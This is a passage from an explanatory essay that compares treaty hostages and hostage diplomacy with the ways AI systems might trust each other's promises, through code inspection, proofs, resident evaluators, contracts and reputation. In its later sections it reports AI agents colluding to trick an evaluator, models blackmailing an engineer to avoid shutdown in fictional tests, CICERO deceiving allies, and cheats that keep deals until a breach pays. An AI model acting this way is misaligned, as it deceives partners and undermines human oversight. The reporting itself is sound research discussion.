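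This history is strong evidence against the idea that Europeans stopped giving hostages because they came to think it wrong to hold innocent people. A narrower moral explanation is still possible, which is that governments became less willing to hand over their own people but no gentler towards their enemies' people. British critics in 1748 were angry that Britons had to go as hostages, but at least some of them wanted France to send hostages too.

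Commanders continued to seize hostages, which also counts against the idea that governments had come to think hostages useless in general. Seizure remained possible when giving hostages became harder, because it requires only troops, while giving a hostage requires two willing governments and some confidence that the holder will return the person.

### From regulation to prohibition

The law was slow to change. The Lieber Code of 1863 regulated hostages, and the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, the main rules for land war, did not mention them. Lau finds that experts were divided just before the First World War. In 1913 the Institute of International Law, a body of leading jurists, said that belligerents must not take enemy nationals as hostages, but the American army's 1914 rules treated the practice as legitimate.

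The courts that tried German commanders after 1945 therefore had little written law to work with. The charter of the main Nuremberg tribunal listed the killing of hostages as a war crime, and the judges held that this was already customary law. In 1947 a British military court in Venice tried Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, partly over the killings in the Ardeatine caves. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that nothing in it made absolutely clear that an innocent person taken in reprisal could never be executed, but the court still convicted Kesselring.

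In the Hostages Trial, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other generals for crimes in the Balkans and Norway. In its 1948 judgment, the tribunal called killing an innocent person for another's crime "abhorrent to every natural law". But it also held that it could not write new law, and that an occupying army could take hostages to keep the population peaceful and execute them as a last resort.

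The tribunal set strict conditions. The army had to announce that it had taken hostages and warn people what further attacks would lead to. The hostages had to have some link to the offenders, though living in the same area could be enough. The number killed could not exceed what the offence justified, and a military court had to oversee the executions. The German army had gone far beyond these limits, so the tribunal could convict List and most of the others without outlawing the practice of executing hostages.

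Other courts went further. A Belgian court found that the Hague Regulations implicitly forbade executing hostages, and in 1949 a British court at Hamburg called such executions murder.

In August 1949 governments banned hostage-taking in the fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime. Article 34 reads in full: "The taking of hostages is prohibited." The convention also bans reprisals against the people it protects, and makes taking hostages a grave breach, so states must prosecute or extradite those responsible. An article common to all four Geneva Conventions extends the ban to civil wars, and two protocols of 1977 repeated it. The 1979 International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages dealt mainly with cases outside armed conflict.

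These prohibitions cannot have caused the decline of treaty hostages, because they came two centuries after the peace of Aix-la-Chapelle, but they may hinder any revival. The 1979 convention defines a hostage-taker as anyone who detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or go on detaining that person in order to make a state or someone else do something as a condition of release. Read literally, this nearly describes what France did with Sussex and Cathcart until Britain returned Cape Breton. The drafters had no reason to consider whether a volunteer living in Paris on his word of honour counts as "detained".

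### Hostage diplomacy

States still hold foreigners to pressure other governments, though they seldom admit it. Lau defines hostage diplomacy as detaining foreign nationals under the guise of national law to coerce another state's foreign policy. She objects to the term because it makes state hostage-taking sound like diplomacy.

In the best-known modern case, a state held hostages openly. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the Iranian government soon endorsed the seizure. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days and demanded that the United States hand over the deposed shah and his property. The legal case was fairly simple because diplomats have immunity, and in 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran had violated it.

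Ordinary travellers have no such immunity, and the state that holds them can cite a criminal charge. In 1986 the Soviet security service arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff in Moscow for possessing secrets, moments after a Soviet contact had given him an envelope. China detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor in December 2018, days after Canada had arrested a Chinese executive at the request of the United States. China released them in September 2021, within hours of the executive's release.

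Iran's detention of Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, who held British and Iranian citizenship, looks more like the older practice of holding a hostage as security for a debt. When Iran arrested her in 2016, Britain owed it nearly £400 million for tanks that the shah had paid for and never received. Britain paid in March 2022, and she flew home. But Britain had never agreed that she should secure the debt, and Iran officially held her for crimes against the state. Because she was also an Iranian citizen, Iran could deny that Britain had any say in her case.

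A treaty hostage secured a particular promise, and both governments knew in advance what would end the detention. In hostage diplomacy, the captor states its demands after the arrest, if at all, and can increase them. Giving in may also encourage another arrest, a risk that keeping a treaty did not carry.

Suppose the home government values the prisoner's freedom at 150, and a concession it values at 50 would raise the chance of release by 80 percentage points. The expected benefit of conceding is 120. The government should concede if it puts the harm from future arrests at 40, because its total loss would be 90, but refuse if it puts that harm at 80, because the total would be 130.

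Governments have therefore tried to deter such arrests. In 2021 Canada launched a non-binding declaration against the use of arbitrary detention in relations between states, which dozens of governments joined. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing the United States to name a country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention" and punish it with sanctions and travel restrictions.

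Iran arrested two French teachers, Cécile Kohler and Jacques Paris, in May 2022. In May 2025 France took Iran to the International Court of Justice, but it dropped the case that September and turned to bargaining. Iranian officials were then talking openly of exchanging the pair for Mahdieh Esfandiari, an Iranian woman facing trial in France. In November Iran moved the teachers from prison to the French embassy in Tehran but did not let them leave the country. Their position was then rather like that of Sussex and Cathcart, who had lived comfortably in Paris, except that no treaty specified what France had to do to bring them home.

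## Could AI systems inspect each other instead of exchanging hostages?

AI systems increasingly act for people and companies whose interests differ, so one system may have to hand over money, data or work first and rely on another's promise to do its part. A system could offer a copy of itself as a hostage, but its owner would keep the original and could make more copies, so H, the hostage's worth to the giver, would be close to zero.

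Inspection looks more promising. An ambassador could watch ports and ministers but had to guess what a government would decide. Lord Stormont, who counted French ships in 1777, guessed wrong. A computer program's behavior is determined by its code and inputs, so anyone who can read and understand the code can, in principle, work out whether the program will keep a promise before relying on that promise.

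### A dilemma between programs

If the two sides in the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of reputation meet only once, neither has to fear retaliation in a later round. Game theorists call keeping the promise "cooperating" and breaking it "defecting". As before, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without some further security, both sides defect.

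Suppose each side submits a program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and each program can read the other before acting. One program always cooperates and another always defects. A third, the copy-matcher, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The table shows what a side gets from each program.

| Program submitted | Other side always cooperates | Other side always defects | Other side uses the copy-matcher |
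|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-matcher | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If both sides submit the copy-matcher, each gets 3. A side that switches to the program that always defects gets only 1, because the copy-matcher detects that the programs differ and defects too. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the outcome is stable. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of outcome a program equilibrium. It occurs in games where each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting.

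A hostage lets one side punish a breach after it has happened. If AI systems can read each other's programs, a breach gains nothing, because the other side reads the program that would carry it out and responds at once. That response is already written into the other side's program, so no one needs the resolve that King Stephen lacked at Newbury when he spared his hostage.

Cooperation is still not guaranteed. Against a program that always defects, no program can earn more than 1, so mutual defection is stable as well. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any pair of choices stable in the original game stays stable when programs can read each other.

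### Exact copies and proofs

The copy-matcher is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, makes the other defect. Two companies working separately would rarely write identical code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to judge every program in advance.

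A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both try this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with programs that look for mathematical proofs. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so nobody can cheat it.

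The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet, because each needs a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the question. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Here, X is the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.

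1. Suppose there is a proof of X.
2. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each therefore cooperates, so X is true.
4. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X without the supposition.
5. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The proof depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the same case to show that the pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

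FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but later work showed that two FairBots still cooperate when each considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have checked a version of this theory by computer, in about 159,000 lines of formal proof. But they had to prove what the programs would do, because running the searches would take impractically long.

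A method that needs less computation uses chance to stop the endless simulation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 0.05, a chain of two such programs running each other ends after 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation from this one only one time in twenty, so it earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

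### Showing only what the agreement requires

An inspector may learn more than he came to check. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war over a territory. The first proposes a division, and the second accepts it or fights. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. It could let inspectors check, but they would also discover the army's weak point, which the first country could then attack.

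An example with invented numbers shows how this can cause a war. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The second country would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so it accepts any share of at least 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. The first country thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the army is strong. If it offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 against a weak army and expects 0.1 from fighting a strong one, for an average of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. It therefore offers 0.3, and the second country fights if its army is strong.

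The war leaves the strong country with an expected 0.7 and the other with 0.1. Both would do better if the strong country could prove its strength and receive 0.75. But if an attack on the weak point then took 0.2 from the strong country, it would end up with 0.55, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program will do the same and will keep to the agreed terms, which here include leaving the weak point alone. A side that submits any other program learns nothing and faces a punishment written into the programs in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can make any achievable outcome stable, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure while being punished. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one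 where no side could do better without another doing worse.

The danger of revealing too much is greater for AI systems, because a partner that reads an entire system may find its owner's secrets, such as the lowest price the owner would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate part of the code. Alternatively, the two sides could put copies of their systems in a secure box, though both would have to trust it. The copies would read each other in full and report only their decisions and what the sides had agreed to disclose. If either copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The owners would lose nothing by this because AI systems are easy to copy, which makes them convenient inspectors even though it makes them poor hostages.

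### Language models as readers

Until recently, programs were bad at reading each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

Language models read code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested them on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the comments removed and the strategies' names disguised, and 84 percent of the time with every other name in the code scrambled as well.

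Suppose a reader cooperates with any program it judges to be cooperative, defects against the rest, and judges correctly with probability a. A program that cooperates then scores 3a on average, while one that defects scores 5(1 − a) + a. Cooperating scores higher if the reader's accuracy is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. At 88 percent accuracy, the cooperative program averages 2.64 and the defecting one 1.48.

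That is a comfortable margin, but the test was probably easier than a real inspection. The strategies came from a public library for research on the game, and the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a language model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included writing about such strategies.

In their main experiment, language models wrote the programs too. Two agents, both based on the model Kimi K2, each submitted a program that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. They did this for ten cycles, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

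The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. Honest agents did worse in a more complicated coin-collecting game, where the plain payoff maximisers won.

The programs examined each other's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, when the agents themselves were reading it between cycles. A language model judge classed only 9.9 percent of the later programs as independent of the opponent's earlier submissions.

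Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In this game, one player reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each strategy to all nine strategies, including the one being applied, for a total of 81 decisions. Sharing with exactly those who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing came second to last with 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with 97.5 and 96.3 percent of Claude's decisions.

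Writing strategies in plain language largely avoids the copy-matcher's problem, since a language model can recognise the same strategy in different words. But when two strategies would each share only if the other did, their text was consistent with both sharing or both taking. Claude chose sharing, which Glass notes reflected the model's disposition and not the strategies themselves. For FairBot, by contrast, a theorem settles this question. Claude also applied every strategy in the experiment, which ensured that each player followed the one it had published.

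Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models much less information. Before a single prisoner's dilemma, they told each model only how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 percent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had found that recent models consistently defect in such dilemmas without this information. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and less often above that. These rates are rough, because the researchers asked each model only ten times per level.

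The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so someone who wanted to cheat such a model might only need to supply a high score. When models judged the similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated the other player as very similar.

### What an inspector can miss

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs can see only part of each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program that an observation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In one set of simulations with eight simple programs, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80 percent confident that the other was of a kind it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every stable outcome was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable,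 and every simulated population reached it. When 50 percent confidence was enough, the threshold was 0.14, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The figures depend on the programs chosen, but the results suggest that better inspection may achieve very little until transparency passes a threshold.

They also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything, which means both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Current AI systems allow such hidden changes in several ways.

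Unlike a short program, a trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts and can sometimes trace how these lead to an answer, but this falls far short of proving that a network will cooperate. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues wrote that they expected interpretability to help, but that much remained to be done to connect their toy programs with large networks. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. Developers may also not want to reveal their code, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring them to do so may be impractical.

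An easier method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kundu and colleagues used another model to search this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. As the similarity score rose, the models' reasoning more often included the argument that similar players would choose alike, in up to 96 percent of cases. This helps explain why they cooperated. But written reasoning can leave out what produced the decision, and developers could train a model to write whatever reassures its partners.

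Testing a system has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that if the other side sees only the answers to a set of test questions, the system can behave differently on everything else. Tests deter a system only if it can't tell them from real dealings.

The system that a partner inspects may also not be the one that acts. DiGiovanni and Clifton list among the practical obstacles that a party has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. An owner could present a cooperative model and use another, or use the same model with different instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an owner who does this gets 5 instead of 3 if nobody notices. If the other side has probability d of discovering the swap in time to defect as well, the owner's expected payoff is 5 − 4d. The owner does better by being honest only if d is more than one half.

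Finally, the owner may retrain or update the system after the inspection. This hardly matters if both sides carry out their promises at once, but France's promise to return Calais ran for eight years, and few AI systems stay unchanged for that long. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's file, would reveal any change to it, but an inspector would still have to check that this file was the one running.

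If AI systems became good at reading each other, people might not always benefit. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to check another, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that the two could use what they know about each other to collude. They cite reports by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of 2026 incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The risk of collusion is a reason for people to do at least some of the inspecting themselves.

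### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest existing equivalent to a resident embassy is a group of people who inspect AI developers and their models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in "An update on independent evaluators", that it had given six METR staff members roughly the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

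Earlier evaluators were more like envoys sent for a single task. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. An early version may differ from the one customers use, so these tests can miss later changes. Other evaluators worked mainly from a company's own account. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted text, but a reviewer working from a company's report has to take many of its statements on trust.

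Inspectors can learn more by working inside a company. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside AI companies could have started running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It drew on an exercise of this kind and on tests of models that the companies had shared.

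Resident evaluators might one day help AI systems trust each other's promises. They could see which model a company was really running and whether it had changed since the last test, which another company's AI system could not find out from outside. If two companies' systems made an agreement, evaluators in each company could confirm that the company was still using the inspected system. This would go well beyond their present job of assessing the risks from a company's models.

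Evaluators also depend on the AI companies whose models they inspect. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve assessments that METR made in partnership with the company concerned, and three, all of Chinese models, that it made without any company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. The law of nations protected an early modern ambassador, and his government could retaliate by detaining the other side's ambassador. If an AI company shut its evaluators out, they could tell the public but could not retaliate.

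## Could law, reputation or trained norms hold AI systems to their agreements?

An inspector may discover that an AI system is about to break an agreement, but cannot punish the breach. A court could punish it if the promiser owns something the court can take, and future partners who hear of it could refuse to deal with whoever was responsible. Training might also produce AI systems that keep their word even when nobody would punish them for breaking it.

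### Who could make an AI system pay?

A third party that enforces an agreement has to know what the two sides promised, see whether they did it, and control something that the side in breach doesn't want to lose. AI systems currently own nothing, but their owners have assets. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders steel and the company doesn't pay, the seller can sue the company. Holding owners liable is probably enough for most of the business that AI agents now do, as long as the owner can control the agent and cares about losing the money.

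The owner could also leave a deposit with someone neutral. David Friedman pointed out that a seller who holds a buyer's cash may look for a pretext to keep it. An escrow agent on a fixed fee gains nothing by cheating either side. Suppose the deposit is 150, and the promiser has an 80 percent chance of losing it after a breach and a 5 percent chance of losing it by mistake after keeping the agreement. On average, a breach costs the promiser (0.80 − 0.05) × 150 = 112.5 more than keeping the agreement, which is enough to deter a breach that would gain 100.

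Neither method is much help if the AI system pursues goals that its owner does not share. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future systems that can carry out long plans, want something different from what people want, and have enough power to do harm. In the paper's model, people and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties would add little deterrence, because existing law lets a company switch off or reprogram its AI system whenever it likes, and the AIs would already expect that.

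In the model, if AIs had a right not to be deleted, people would still make AIs work for them but would treat them somewhat better, so that AIs got 1,500 and people 3,500. Neither side could then do better by changing its behaviour, but this result depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs from attacking, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The right would also be hard to trust, because whatever it gives the AIs comes from people, who could later repeal it.

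Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should instead have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations already do. They expect people and AIs to make many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, which a court can handle. They don't expect a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Both sides gain from the small bargains, so each has a reason to keep the other around. In the model, a surprise attack brings 2,000 more than peace without trade. If trade is worth 300 a year to each side, a side that expects at least seven years of it does better by keeping the peace.

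An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it. Schelling's remark that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits would then apply to AI systems too. They could sue each other or put up their own deposits.

The argument works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that even if AIs become better than people at every job, the AIs' time may be so valuable that they would rather pay people to do the less important jobs. This reasoning, which economists call comparative advantage, shows that some trade will be worthwhile, but not how much that trade will be worth. If it were worth only 30 a year, it would take 67 years to outweigh the gain from an attack.

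AIs might also use their earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights are, on balance, likely to reduce the danger wherever those rights make any difference. This seems most plausible while the two sides are similarly strong. An AI that was growing stronger could keep every contract until it no longer needed its partners. People could also repeal the rights, though they would have less reason to because they would profit from the contracts.

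### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers were studying how AI agents keep and break agreements before language models became widespread. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used a game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players need each other's support to advance, but the rules let them break any promise.

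The researchers gave their game-playing programs two simple ways to make agreements about the next turn. In one, a pair of programs could agree not to attack each other. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves each would make. When agreements were binding, programs that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that could not.

The researchers then let some programs break their agreements. The more sophisticated of these calculated their best move assuming their partners would keep the agreement, and won two to three times as often as honest programs.

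Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against cheating. Some programs stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with them. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) calls this a mild reaction, so the team also built programs that punished cheats. After a breach, these programs gave as much weight to reducing the cheat's chance of winning as to increasing their own. When most of the players were punishers, the cheats won less often than the punishers.

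Finally, the researchers optimised a cheat to play against six punishers. It waited until a breach would bring a large gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7 percent of its agreements, and in the few games where it broke one, it did so late. When the agreements were simple promises of peace, the breach came on average at turn 82 of 101. The cheat won more than half of the games in which it broke an agreement, but across all games it won only 1 to 2 percent more often than the punishers.

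Punishment by other players was enough to enforce almost all agreements without a court. But a partner who relied on the cheat's excellent record would have misjudged what the cheat would do when it had the most to gain from a breach. The cheat behaved much like the AI that keeps its contracts until it no longer needs its partners.

Punishing another player also leaves the punisher worse off, so each player has a reason to let others do it. Kramár and colleagues found that this kept a population of punishers from being completely stable.

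### Contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate better when they can negotiate in ordinary words and write their own terms. Two copies of the same model had to cross a small board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour for each square. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. A player earned 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for each chip it had left. Players could promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but they could also break these promises.

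Without contracts, the six models failed to keep 32 percent of such promises on average, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1 percent and Qwen-3-30B 94 percent.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. In one version, a separate judge model turned the agreement into code, both players approved it, and the game made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay scored zero for the whole game. In another, the judge reread the players' conversation before each move to decide whether their agreement applied.

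On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract. This rose to 79 percent with a coded contract but fell to 46 percent with a contract in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average too few for both players to finish without more trading. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades, and when they rejected a trade, they nearly always gave the contract as a reason. An agreement that covers only part of what the parties need can therefore leave them worse off if it makes them stop looking for the rest.

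On some boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score on these boards by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A stronger player that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to sign. These results are somewhat rough, since Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, and all six models date from 2025.

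Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of getting models to cooperate. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in every combination. In the contract version, each player proposed a contract that would move points between players depending on what they did, and the players voted on which one to use. In another version, players could let a neutral mediator play for them. In a third, they met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. To test reputation, the researchers gave each player a new partner every round and showed it what that partner had recently done.

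The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0 means that everyone defected and 100 that everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including what partners' earlier partners had done | 23% | Not measured |
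| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best, but the software in this experiment enforced every one of them, so q was 1 in the terms used for hostages. The results show what AI systems could gain from a reliable enforcer, but not who would enforce contracts outside a game.

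### What would a record attach to?

Reputation did worst of the arrangements in the table, even though the researchers gave every player an accurate record it could not escape. Outside the laboratory, people can start and stop AI agents at will, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that they may therefore lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs.

A record of past conduct helps partners predict what an AI system will do only if whatever earned the record still behaves the same way. It deters breaches only if someone who can prevent them would be harmed by a bad record. A human trader meets both conditions, but with AI systems the two are often split between different parties, because one company may train the model while thousands of others use it.

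Copies of a model that have the same instructions will usually behave alike, so the record of one is good evidence about the rest. But this shared reputation may not deter breaches. Suppose 1,000 owners each use a copy, and one copy's breach earns its owner $100 but costs every owner $1 in lost trust. Together the owners lose $1,000, but the one responsible still gains $99. Deterring that owner would require a record of the owner's breaches as well as the model's.

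When a new version of a model replaces an old one, it may behave differently, so the old version's record is less useful for predicting what it will do. But the company that made both versions still wants customers, so it has a reason to protect that record.

Reputation also deters breaches less if an owner can change names. Suppose a good record is worth 300 to an owner, and starting again under a new name costs 20. A breach then costs the owner at most 20. Partners can raise this cost by trusting newcomers only with small jobs at first. If that probation costs a newcomer 150 in lost business, a breach costs up to 170, but honest newcomers also lose the 150.

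International law answers some similar questions about states. For example, a change of government does not end a state's obligations. In 1923 the American chief justice, William Howard Taft, arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica and held that the acts of a ruler who had seized power could bind Costa Rica, even though Britain had never recognised him. The Soviet government repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, but the creditors did not forget them, and in 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the matter.

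When a state breaks up, whether one of the remaining states counts as the old one depends partly on what other states accept. In 1991 Russia claimed to be the same state as the Soviet Union. Other governments agreed, and Russia kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and eventually took over the Soviet foreign debt. Serbia and Montenegro made the same claim about Yugoslavia the next year, but the United Nations rejected it, and they joined as a new member in 2000. A new name changes very little. When Persia asked foreigners to call it Iran in 1935, nobody thought this cancelled its debts.

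A new version of an AI model is rather like a new government, and the company that runs it is like the state, so partners could reasonably hold the company to promises made by the model's earlier versions. The comparison works less well for copies, because a state cannot produce a thousand equal successors overnight and has territory where its creditors can find it.

Something else would have to make AI agents easy to find. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which would allow reputation systems like those of online marketplaces. Somebody would also have to monitor what the agents did and check that owners were running the agents they claimed to run. Because this monitoring threatens privacy, Hammond and colleagues recommend research on cryptographic methods that could confirm such facts without revealing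 everything else.

### How language models use a record

Fixed identities would not be enough if AI systems used the records poorly. In the reputation games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, so a player gained little from a good record. The models did respond to bad behaviour, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected.

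More information also reduced cooperation, which fell from 32 to 23 percent when the models learned whom their partner had defected against. In theory, a player should want to know this, because defecting against a cheat is different from defecting against an honest player. The models also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely. The theory of reputation assumes the opposite, because a reputation is worth less when there is less future in which to use it. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that long histories may be hard for the models to handle.

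Gossip may sustain cooperation better than a bare list of past moves. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which self-interested language models wrote messages about each other. They kept cooperating when each read the others' messages before deciding.

According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), cooperation in a successful 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes depended on favourable starting conditions, and the designers of RepuNet, another successful earlier system, included altruistic agents from the start.

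Gossip is also less useful when agents disagree about the facts. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites Hilbe and colleagues (2018) on simple rules for judging others, such as excusing a player that refuses to help a cheat. Some of the best-known rules become unstable when each agent has its own incomplete and sometimes mistaken information, because agents then disagree about who deserves a bad reputation. Britain and France disagreed in a similar way in the West Indies after 1748, when each thought it was honouring the agreement to evacuate the islands.

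### Could training make a promise reliable?

An AI system that valued keeping its word would keep it even when nobody was watching. But to rely on that, its partners would need to know that the value held in situations unlike those in its training, and that the developer had not changed it since.

An early attempt at honesty training had poor results. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, a system that played the game Diplomacy and negotiated in ordinary language, and said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of the games and found that CICERO planned deceptions, broke deals and betrayed allies when they were no longer useful.

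Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It has since reported better results with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test using fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

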